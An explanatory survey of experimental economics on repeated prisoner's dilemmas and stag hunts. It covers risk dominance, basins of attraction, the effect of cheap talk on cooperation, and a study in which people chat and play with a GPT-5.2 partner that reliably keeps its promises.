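The payoffs in Bosworth's game would lead one to expect a weak relationship. Someone who cares only about average earnings needs to be 71% sure that his partner will hunt stag before he does so himself, and someone who values money at its square root needs to be 85% sure. The two choose differently only if they think the chance that their partner will hunt stag is between 71% and 85%. Both hunt hare if they think it is lower, and both hunt stag if they think it is higher.

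## When does repetition make cooperation safe enough?

In most of the experiments so far, players soon moved on to a new partner. If the same two players expect to meet again, a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt, as in Skyrms's example with payoffs of 7.5, 7, 5 and 4. With those payoffs, playing Grim (cooperating until the partner defects) is better than always defecting only if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to play Grim too. Repetition made cooperation possible in that game but not safe, because a player who sees only an even chance that the partner plays Grim should still always defect.

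### Two thresholds

The *continuation probability* of a repeated game, δ, is the chance that it goes on for another round. If δ is 3/4, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds on average. Economists call such games infinitely repeated because the players never know that a round is the last. A *supergame* is one complete repeated game against one partner.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) compares games with different payoffs by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing the result by R − P. Mutual cooperation then yields 1 per round and mutual defection yields 0. Defecting on a cooperator yields 1 + g, where g measures temptation. Cooperating with a defector yields −ℓ, where ℓ measures the loss from being exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, R = 10, P = 5 and S = 1, g is 0.4 and ℓ is 0.8.

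Suppose both players choose between Grim and Always Defect. Two Grim players cooperate in every round. A player who always defects gets 1 + g from a Grim partner in the first round and nothing after that, while the Grim partner loses ℓ once and then defects as well. Your expected total for the supergame is therefore:

| | Partner plays Grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| You play Grim | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
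| You always defect | 1 + g | 0 |

This is a stag hunt if Grim is the better reply to Grim, which requires 1/(1 − δ) to be larger than 1 + g. If the two are equal, Grim is still a best reply. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy, Grim is worth half of 1/(1 − δ) − ℓ, and Always Defect is worth half of 1 + g. Cooperation is therefore risk dominant if

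δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

The loss ℓ appears only in the second condition, because two players who are sure of each other never suffer it. In the example, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.29, and it is risk dominant once δ reaches 0.55. If S fell from 1 to −9, the first threshold would stay at 0.29 and the second would rise to 0.76.

Putting the four totals into the formula for p* gives the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect:

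p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

When δ is below the first threshold, no belief makes Grim the better choice, so the basin is 1. In the example, choosing Grim requires you to be 97% sure that your partner will also play it when δ = 0.3, 57% sure when δ = 0.5, 24% sure when δ = 0.75 and 9% sure when δ = 0.9. The required confidence falls because a longer game increases what two Grim players earn together, while a Grim player who meets a defector still loses ℓ in only one round.

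### What the two strategies leave out

Real players can choose from infinitely many strategies. They can forgive a defection after a few rounds, defect first and cooperate later, or take turns exploiting each other. The theory of repeated games does little to narrow the choice, because its *folk theorem* shows that if players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure on their own can arise in equilibrium.

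Grim is still a reasonable stand-in for the cooperative strategies. Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo, who first applied risk dominance to repeated games in this way, showed that if any cooperative strategy risk dominates Always Defect, Grim does too. Grim and tit-for-tat both limit the damage from a defector to one round. *Win-stay, lose-shift* cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice and defects otherwise, so against a player who always defects, it would cooperate every second round and lose ℓ each time.

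A more serious simplification is that players are unsure about their partner only in the first round, since with only two strategies, that round reveals which one the partner is using. A real player may still wonder after five rounds of cooperation when the partner will stop, or wonder after a defection whether it was a mistake. The formula also assumes that players care only about their own average earnings.

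### Six games at New York University

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested these conditions on 266 students. In every game T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student played only one of the six combinations of R and δ. After each round, the computer decided at random whether the supergame continued, and after each supergame, the students got new randomly chosen partners. Each student played between 23 and 77 supergames in about 50 minutes.

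Raising R lowers both g and ℓ, since both are relative to R − P. The table gives the two thresholds, the basin and the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a supergame.

| δ | R | δ needed for equilibrium | δ needed for risk dominance | Basin of Always Defect | Cooperation, first supergame | Cooperation, all supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
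| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

Across all supergames, students cooperated more when the basin was smaller, except that they cooperated slightly more at a basin size of 0.81 than at 0.72. The margin by which δ exceeds the equilibrium threshold predicts cooperation less well. It is larger with δ = 1/2 and R = 48 than with δ = 3/4 and R = 40, but students cooperated much less in the first game. Basin size, which also depends on ℓ, ranks the two games correctly.

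These differences barely appeared in the first supergame. With R = 32 or 48, students began by cooperating equally often whether δ was 1/2 or 3/4, and with R = 40 they cooperated less when δ was 3/4. The differences emerged with experience. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in supergames that began in the session's first ten rounds to 5.5% in those that began in rounds 111 to 120. Where it could be an equilibrium but was not risk dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was risk dominant, it rose from 47% to 71%.

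This kind of learning resembles the village where each hunter responds to what the others did last time. If more students cooperate at the start than the basin requires, cooperating earns more than defecting and should spread, and if fewer do, it should die out. Five of the six games fit this pattern. The exception is δ = 1/2 with R = 48, where 57% cooperated in the first supergame, well above the basin of 0.38, but only 39% did over the whole session. One possible reason is that some students who cooperated in the first round were not playing Grim. Over all rounds of that first supergame, students cooperated only 41% of the time.

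Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, students cooperated less in the last supergame than in the first. But all three sessions with δ = 3/4 and R = 48 reached high cooperation.

### Fifteen studies together

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, who introduced the random ending in 1978, found only a modest effect of repetition. First-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as δ increased from 0.105 to 0.895. Their participants played a single supergame at each value of δ, against a programmed opponent whose strategy they did not know.

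Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey helps explain this weak result. It pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that people in their first supergame, with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, would cooperate only about 13 percentage points more often at the highest δ than at the lowest. By the fifteenth supergame, the difference would be 61 points, with 20% cooperation at the lowest δ and 81% at the highest.

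The next table gives first-round cooperation in the pooled data. The first two rows divide the games by whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, and the last two divide the same games by whether it is risk dominant.

| Games in which cooperation is | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| An equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
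| Risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When cooperation can be an equilibrium but is not risk dominant, experienced people cooperate about as rarely as they do in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. This is a problem for the many economic models that assume firms will collude whenever collusion can be an equilibrium. Even when cooperation is risk dominant, cooperation rates are high only when the basin is small. By the fifteenth supergame, shrinking the basin clearly raises cooperation only if the basin is already below one half.

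One or both of the survey's authors co-wrote the papers that supplied 73% of the participants, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data. The survey can't establish whether the basin is the best measure, because the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold predicts cooperation about as well, and the two measures are very closely correlated in the games that experimenters happened to choose.

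### The price of being exploited

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) tested the role of ℓ by changing the payoff for cooperating alone. People responded to this change even though the payoff has no effect on whether mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, so the existence of that equilibrium was not all that mattered. In one of these games, δ was 3/4, g was 1 and ℓ was 8, so being exploited once cancelled the gain from eight rounds of mutual cooperation.

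The survey's pooled data include three other games with the same δ and g but a smaller loss. In all four games, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/2.

| ℓ | Basin of Always Defect | First-round cooperation, supergame 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0% |

The figures come from several laboratories, and the last row is based on a single session with 20 people. Even so, the decline is hard to explain without assuming that players fear being exploited, since temptation and the expected length of the game are the same in every row.

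A longer game only partly made up for a large loss. When g was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5, 5% of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame at δ = 3/4, and 30% cooperated at δ = 7/8, where cooperation was risk dominant. In another study, also with δ = 7/8 but with g and ℓ both one third, the rate was 86%.

### Learning from partners

In the pooled data, people whose last partner began by cooperating are 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next supergame, which is usually with a different partner. This makes sense if people are estimating how many cooperators there are. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore end up cooperating at different rates because their early partners happened to behave differently, particularly if people's beliefs start out close to p*.

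People are also about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a supergame that lasted 15 rounds than after one that lasted 5. Most already know how long to expect a game to last. When Dal Bó asked participants in an earlier experiment, 71% gave the exact average length for δ = 1/2 and 56% did for δ = 3/4. Long games may encourage cooperation by teaching people how much it can earn them, or by changing the expectations of the minority who misjudge the odds.

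Personality seems to matter less. The survey finds no reliable link between cooperation and risk aversion, gender, patience or generosity in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium. How much people trusted or repaid others in a trust game did not predict their cooperation either. Intelligence may be a partial exception. In one experiment with a high δ, groups with higher and lower test scores cooperated at similar rates at first, but only the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate. In another experiment, most participants said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run.

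### The strategies people use

If people cooperated more in longer games but never punished anyone, the theory would correctly predict the increase but give the wrong reason for it. It is difficult to find out whether people would punish a defection, because two people who cooperate throughout never reveal how they would have responded to one. They could be playing Grim or tit-for-tat, or they might cooperate whatever happened.

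Researchers have either looked for the mix of strategies that best fits everyone's choices over many supergames, allowing for mistakes, or asked people to write down a plan in advance. Dal Bó and Fréchette report results from both methods for games with the same values of δ, g and ℓ as four of those played at New York University.

| δ | R | Always Defect, inferred | Grim or tit-for-tat, inferred | Always Defect, stated | Grim or tit-for-tat, stated |
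|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 91% | 7% | 53% | 11% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 49% | 24% | 25% | 55% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 66% | 23% | 47% | 20% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0% | 57% | 12% | 65% |

The exact shares differ between the two methods, partly because they were used with different participants and allow for different sets of strategies. With both methods, when cooperation becomes less risky, people give up Always Defect for strategies that punish defection. Very few people in these games cooperated unconditionally. The two-strategy model therefore captures an important part of what people do, though tit-for-tat is often more common than Grim.

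People also use tit-for-tat when punishing a defection isn't in their interest. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other, and a patient player would often do better to overlook the first offense. Some players use *suspicious tit-for-tat*, which means they start by defecting and then copy their partner. This strategy accounted for up to 14% of strategies in the studies the survey covers. These players look like defectors in the first round but would cooperate with anyone who cooperated first and forgave the initial defection.

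### Playing against a known strategy

If people hold back because they doubt their partner, they should cooperate in long games once that doubt is gone. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) replaced the partner with a computer program that played Grim. Participants knew this and had to pass a quiz about it. In each round, they also saw the program's upcoming move before choosing their own. They therefore had no reason to fear betrayal, and no human partner to be kind to.

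The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, so g was 1 and always cooperating was the best policy whenever δ was above 1/2. At δ = 0.7, always cooperating earned an average of 250 points and always defecting earned 190. At δ = 0.4, always defecting earned more, 140 points compared with 125. In the main experiment, 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 online workers each played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7.

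Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Using the estimates in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Duffy and colleagues calculate that with human partners, cooperation would rise only from 46% to 56% among beginners, and from 16% to 63% after 25 supergames. The students responded more strongly to δ when they knew what their partner would do, as the theory of strategic uncertainty predicts. The online workers responded less than the students, with cooperation rising from 26% to 74%.

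This comparison is limited because Duffy and colleagues had no matching group that played the same games with human partners. Their participants also saw δ change from game to game, which may have drawn their attention to it.

At δ = 0.7, students mistakenly defected in about a quarter of their first-round choices, although they were playing a program and had no one to distrust. At δ = 0.4, where defecting would have earned them more, over half of the participants cooperated in the first round. Only 2 of the 100 students made the best choice in all 48 rounds they played. About half cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points because the program never went back to cooperating after a defection. People with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking made this mistake less often.

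Many participants also tried to guess when a supergame would end, cooperating at first and then defecting in what they hoped was the last round. Of the students, 78% switched from cooperation to defection at least once. Switching became more common with experience, rising from 10% of the students' supergames in the first half of the session to 14% in the second. Such timing makes no sense when the chance of another round never changes, because if defecting is a bad idea in the first round, it is still a bad idea in the fifth.

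In an experiment with human partners, a defection after several rounds of cooperation would probably look like a loss of trust. Duffy and colleagues' results suggest that it may instead be an attempt to gain by defecting near the end of the game, and that some first-round defections are simply errors. A small basin can't prevent either kind of defection. People also cooperated in short games with a computer, which weakens the case for treating such cooperation as a sign of kindness.

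### More than two players

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) extends the basin to games in which cooperation succeeds only if all N players cooperate. Each player earned $20 a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Cooperating cost a player either $9 or $1 compared with defecting, whatever the others did. When the cost was $9, a player who cooperated while anyone else defected got $2, and a player who defected while all the others cooperated got $29.

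To extend the formula, let x be the cost of cooperating divided by the $9 gain from mutual cooperation, so x is 1 or 1/9. A Grim player pays x in the first round for certain. If all the others play Grim too, he then gains 1 in each later round, of which he can expect δ/(1 − δ). Grim is therefore the better strategy if the chance that all the others play it is above

x(1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 3/4, this is 1/3 when cooperating costs $9 and 1/27 when it costs $1. If the other players decide independently, each must play Grim with a probability above the (N − 1)th root of that number. For four players and a cost of $9, this is the cube root of 1/3, or 0.69. If the others' choices are perfectly correlated, group size makes no difference and the basin stays at 0.33.

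Boczoń and colleagues chose the group sizes and costs to separate these two assumptions. They recruited 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh for four games, each with 20 supergames. The cooperation rates below are for the last five supergames and come from the working paper of the same title by Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021).

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Basin if others are independent | Basin if others are correlated | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, later rounds |
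|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 36% | 18% |

Going from two players to four at the same cost almost eliminated cooperation, so people clearly did not treat the others as a single bloc. The independent version predicts later rounds well in the two games with a basin of 0.33, where cooperation was 45% and 41%, but less well in the two games with a basin of 0.69, where cooperation was 1% and 18%. However, no player in either of the 0.69 games saw all the others cooperate in any round of the last five supergames.

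First-round choices fit the formula poorly. With the same basin of 0.33, 79% of people cooperated when it cost $1 and 50% did when it cost $9. A low cost apparently encourages people to try cooperating, even when it is unlikely that everyone else will. Later rounds are a more useful measure for a company or state that wants to know whether cooperation will last.

Boczoń and colleagues also switched some participants between groups of four and pairs halfway through the session. These participants did not adjust immediately, but with experience their cooperation moved toward the usual level for the new group size. People who had cooperated little in groups of four could therefore still come to cooperate more in pairs.

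Another variation required only two of the four players to cooperate. People cooperated less than in pairs where both had to cooperate. The four had to work out which two would cooperate, and each preferred to benefit without cooperating.

### When the end is known

In theory, players who care only about money will defect in every round if they know which round is last, however long the game is. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Defecting in the second-to-last round then brings no later punishment either, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument is called *backward induction*.

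Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyzed earlier experiments together with a new one and found that people do not start out this way. They used the basin of Always Defect to measure how attractive cooperation is at the start. In a game with a fixed number of rounds H, two Grim players earn H in total, so the basin becomes

p* = ℓ / (H − 1 − g + ℓ).

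With g = 0.4 and ℓ = 0.8, the basin of attraction of always defecting has size 0.24 for four rounds and 0.11 for eight. Its size accounted for an important part of the differences in initial cooperation between games, even though backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of them.

As people gained experience, they came to cooperate until some planned round, as long as their partner did too, and then defect. The first defection gradually moved to earlier rounds, the direction backward induction predicts. But this shift is slow, and people may still cooperate for much of a game even after playing many games.

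The formula gives the same basin for four fixed rounds as for a random ending with an average of four rounds, because the expected totals are the same. But in an experiment by Dal Bó (2005), people cooperated significantly more in prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending than in those with a fixed ending and the same expected length. A later comparison using contributions to a public good found no such difference in average cooperation, though contributions fell more sharply toward a fixed end. The basin helps predict whether people will begin to cooperate, but it does not account for a player's incentive to defect just before a known end.

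Reuben and Suetens (2012) tested that incentive directly. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random ending could make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more when the game was going to continue. Some could also respond to their partner's move, but few returned a partner's cooperation in the last round. People often repay trust in one-shot trust games, but most of the cooperation in this experiment was meant to get the partner to cooperate in later rounds.

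## Does talking first make people cooperate?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants could not send each other messages. A stag hunter refuses to cooperate only because he doubts that his partner will, so a promise from her should help if he believes it. Such promises are *cheap talk*, meaning messages that do not bind the sender or directly change the payoffs. Game theorists disagree about whether a rational player has any reason to believe them.

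### Why a promise might mean nothing

Aumann (1990) argued that a hunter would promise to hunt stag whatever he planned to do, and this argument persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance. In Aumann's game (R = 9, T = 8, P = 7, S = 0), even a hare hunter earns 8 instead of 7 if his partner believes the promise and hunts stag. Aumann wrote that an agreement to hunt stag therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do". The promise leaves the partner no surer of him than before, and she has to be more than 7/8 sure that he will hunt stag before she does so herself.

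The argument requires T > P, meaning that a hare is worth more when the other hunter goes after the stag. If it is worth less, a hare hunter would rather tell the truth.

### Promises worth keeping

Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that the argument is compelling if a hunter chooses his action before his message, but he thought the matter was unclear if the hunter speaks first. Suppose a hunter who speaks first promises to hunt stag, plans to hunt hare, and expects his partner to believe him. He will get 8 if he hunts hare as planned but 9 if he hunts stag, so he has a reason to keep his promise. However, he will keep it only if he is more than 7/8 sure that she will hunt stag too.

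Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties a promise can have. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two colleagues want to eat together and one names a restaurant, her message has both properties, because a lie would send him to a different restaurant from hers. A promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has neither, because the speaker earns more by breaking it and wants the listener to cooperate whether or not she keeps it.

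In Aumann's stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects to be believed wants to keep it. But it is not self-signaling, because a hunter who plans to break it also wants to be believed. Aumann thinks this makes the promise worthless. Farrell and Rabin see merit in his argument but suspect that talking would still make the hunters much more likely to hunt stag together.

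Rationality alone can't settle the disagreement. If listeners ignore all messages, speakers have no reason to choose one message over another, so the messages carry no information and listeners are right to ignore them. This is an equilibrium in every game with cheap talk, even when the colleagues are choosing a restaurant. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in the restaurant case, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Experiments can test whether asking that question makes people distrust a promise to hunt stag.

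### What players did with messages

Cooper and colleagues added messages to their stag hunt, in which each hunter earned 1,000 points for a shared stag and always earned 800 for a hare. Without messages, no pair hunted stag together in the last 11 of 22 rounds. When one player could announce a plan, 53% of pairs hunted stag together, and the figure was 90% when both announced plans at the same time. A second message may help because a player who has promised to hunt stag still has to guess what a silent partner will do.

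Some versions of the game had a third, cooperative action, but a player could always do better by choosing a different one. In these versions, one-way messages led more pairs to the better equilibrium, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failure.

These results don't test Aumann's argument, because T equals P in this stag hunt, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) therefore compared this game with one in which a hare hunter gets 900 if the partner hunts stag and 700 if not. Each of 160 students in Manchester played ten rounds of one of the two games, with a new partner every round. In half of the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on their screens.

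| | Cooper's payoffs (T = P = 800) | Aumann's type of payoffs (T = 900, P = 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Players who announced stag | 86% | 81% |
| Both hunted stag, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunted stag, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Agreements to hunt stag that both players kept | 93% | 25% |

Players promised to hunt stag about equally often in both games, but they kept those promises much less often in the second. Even after both players had announced stag, only half hunted it, far below the 7/8 needed to make stag the better choice. Announcing stag and then hunting hare was the most profitable policy. Messages also increased mismatches from 27% of pairs to 47%. These rates imply that average earnings per round rose from 684 to 886 points in Cooper's game but fell slightly in the second, from 649 to 638.

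Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which a hare hunter does better if the partner hunts hare too (T = 700, P = 900), so nobody has a reason to lie. Players kept 72% of their agreements to hunt stag, but they announced stag only about half the time and settled on hare. People may use honest messages to secure 900 from the safe choice rather than try for 1,000 with the risky one.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports evidence to the contrary. Charness ran experiments with 252 people in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one player marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a slip of paper, and the other read it before both chose. He used three stag hunts, all with R = 90, T = 80 and P = 70, and set S at 50, 10 or 0. The game with S = 0 is Aumann's with every payoff multiplied by ten.

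| Game | Order of play | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | No message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt | Message, then action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt | Action, then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Message, then action | 79% | 2% |

In the second row, senders kept 94% of their promises to hunt stag, and the rate at which both players hunted stag was nearly the same whether S was 50, 10 or 0. This contradicts Aumann's claim that such promises carry no information. Feeling bound by what they had written can't by itself explain why senders kept their promises, since senders in the prisoner's dilemma kept only about 10% of their promises to cooperate.

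The third row shows a test of Farrell's remark about timing. Senders wrote down their action before their message, and receivers knew this. Of the six groups that played this way, two hunted stag almost all the time, two soon hunted almost only hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, the difference from play without messages isn't significant on the strictest statistical test. A sender learns nothing between the two steps, so the order shouldn't matter to a purely logical player. It may matter to real people because a promise from someone who has already chosen is more obviously self-serving.

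Clark's experiment supports Aumann, at least in the weaker form that people trust a promise less when a liar would make it too. But when Charness used Clark's payoffs with one-way messages in Barcelona, both players hunted stag in 84% of pairs, so the payoffs alone can't explain why he found so much more cooperation than Clark did. Charness suggests that simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret, that a message on paper may be more credible than one on a screen, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. The first explanation is incomplete, because two-way messages worked better than one-way messages with Cooper's payoffs.

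Clark's comparison better tests whether the incentive to lie matters, because only the payoffs changed between his games. Charness's results show that people can overcome this incentive, but it is still unclear when they will.

### Going first

A hunter who can't convince his partner with words may be able to convince her by going after the stag before she chooses. If she sees him do it, her best reply is to join him, even in Aumann's game. A hunter who wants a hare can't fake this, because going after the stag means giving up the hare.

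The first mover still has to trust his partner to understand what she has seen and act in her own interest. In the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 5, S = 1), he should hunt stag if he thinks the probability that she will follow him is greater than 4/9. If they moved at the same time, he would need to think the probability that she would hunt stag was greater than 2/3.

Moving first doesn't solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With T = 12, a second mover who sees her partner cooperate gets 12 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. A first mover who expects her to care only about her own payoff therefore defects, which gets him 5 instead of 1. Seeing his move removes the second mover's fear of being exploited but not her temptation to defect, as in the trust game.

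When players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma take turns within each round, only the first mover risks cooperating alone, and a second mover who exploits him may lose his cooperation in later rounds. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* predicts that more players will coordinate on cooperation when they move in turn than when they move at the same time. It predicts still more cooperation when they can talk, because it assumes that many people dislike lying.

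### Talking before a repeated game

Aumann's argument also applies to repeated games. In Skyrms's example, a player who always defects gets 7 against Grim and 5 against another defector, so he wants his partner to play Grim and has a reason to promise to play it himself. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that agree to restrict their output. Even a firm that planned to cheat would want the other to keep the agreement. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments generally justify this.

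Most evidence from repeated prisoner's dilemmas suggests that talking first increases cooperation. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), some people could chat freely before each supergame, some before every round, and some not at all. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and the continuation probability was 0.8. Chance reversed the effect of one action in ten, so a player who chose to cooperate sometimes hurt their partner as much as defecting would have.

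In one version, players could see what their partner had really chosen. One chat before play raised cooperation from 26% to 79%, and chatting before every round raised it to 90%, according to rates that *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) recalculated from the original data. In other versions, players saw only a result that chance might have reversed. After one chat, players still started out cooperating, but cooperation then declined unless they could keep talking. A player who seems to have been exploited can't tell whether his partner defected or chance reversed the choice, and talking again lets them clear this up. An earlier version of the paper by Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) also found that people who could talk were slower to punish and quicker to forgive.

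According to Andres (2024) in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, talk reduces doubt but does not remove it. He calculates how large the continuation probability δ must be for Grim to beat Always Defect, given how likely a player thinks the partner is to cooperate. He treats 50% as the natural belief without talk and suggests about 90% after an agreement to cooperate. The next table applies his formula to the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, R = 10 and P = 5.

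| Belief that the partner will play Grim | δ needed if S = 1 | δ needed if S = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If talking made people certain that their partners would cooperate, the payoff from being exploited (S) would no longer matter. In Andres's experiments, changing S still affected cooperation among people who had talked. In Charness's one-shot stag hunts, it made almost no difference after a promise. A stag hunter gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator, whereas a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can gain in the current round by breaking his word.

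Talking first can increase cooperation, but it can't replace a reason to keep the agreement. In a four-player dilemma, Boczoń and colleagues found that chat raised the share of players who cooperated at first from almost none to nearly all. But Andres reports that the benefit of chat faded when the chance of another round was so low that defection was the only equilibrium. Players then had no incentive to keep a promise to cooperate, even if others believed it.

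The kind of talk also matters. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011), strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase cooperation, and some reduced it.

### Talking to an AI partner

Anwar and Georgalos used Dvorak and Fehrler's payoffs, continuation probability and seven supergames, but replaced most of the human partners with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Their 234 participants, at laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham, knew whether they were playing with an AI or a person. Actions always took effect as chosen. The AI kept no memory from one supergame to the next, so participants effectively had a new partner each time. They earned £14.89 on average.

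One group of participants couldn't chat with the AI, a second chatted with it once before each supergame, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round. The table shows the share of rounds in which participants cooperated, and the estimated share of participants who used each of four strategies. The rest used one of two less common strategies.

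| Partner | Chat | Cooperation | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% | 40% | 40% | 9% | 6% |
| AI | Once | 84% | 2% | 56% | 8% | 14% |
| AI | Every round | 85% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 40% |
| Human | Every round | 76% | 5% | 28% | 40% | 15% |

A single conversation with the AI raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. Between humans, Dvorak and Fehrler had found that chatting before every round added another 11 points. The effect of a single conversation with the AI appeared in the first round of each supergame and didn't fade with experience.

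One weakness of the experiment is that the two groups who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the group with human partners played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos used the same software and instructions in both places and expected no difference between the students. A difference between two British universities probably can't explain a gap of 35 points, but it could more easily explain the smaller gap between AI and human partners.

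That gap was 8 percentage points in the AI's favor, which was borderline statistically significant, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. Earlier experiments often found a *machine penalty*, in which people cooperate less with machines than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos found no such penalty when people could talk to their partners. They can't tell whether talking removed a penalty, because no group played with human partners without talking.

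The strategies seem to differ more than the cooperation rates. With chat before every round, people tended to copy a human partner's last move (tit-for-tat), but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. These estimates are less certain than they look, because the cooperative strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and fewer than one in six rounds followed a defection in the groups that chatted with the AI. The absence of tit-for-tat against the AI is statistically clear, but the difference in unconditional cooperation (40% with the AI, 15% with a human) could be due to chance.

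#### What the AI contributed

The AI cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of supergames in every condition, and its later choices mostly resembled tit-for-tat. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of supergames, and the human defected first in nearly all of those breakdowns. With chat, it broke down in about 30%, and the human still usually defected first.

The AI was just as willing to cooperate without chat, so its behavior alone can't explain the jump from 49% to 84%. The conversation changed what people did, presumably by changing what they expected. Without chat, people had to find out for themselves that the AI was willing to cooperate, and they partly did. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three supergames to 52% in the last three. Their caution lost them points. Over five rounds, the average length of a supergame,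 always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns 150 points, while always defecting earns 105.

The AI's reliability may explain why one conversation was enough. People who chat before every round can repair an agreement after a defection, but there is little to repair when a partner rarely defects first. This reliability also limits how far the result extends, because nobody in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment had to deal with an AI that made promises and broke them. They used only one model with one set of instructions.

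#### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said in the chats with what they then chose. Players who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 94% of cases when they chatted only once and 98% when they chatted before every round. Players who threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner defected.

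These counts include the AI's own messages, although Anwar and Georgalos describe them as findings about the participants. In the condition with chat before every round, people made threats in 1.6% of their 849 turns, or about 14 times. Most of the 108 threats must have come from the AI, as did nearly all of the conditional promises. The figures mainly show that GPT-5.2 kept its promises and often forgave a defection it had threatened to punish. People cooperated in about 85% of rounds after talking to the AI, which is better evidence that they followed through.

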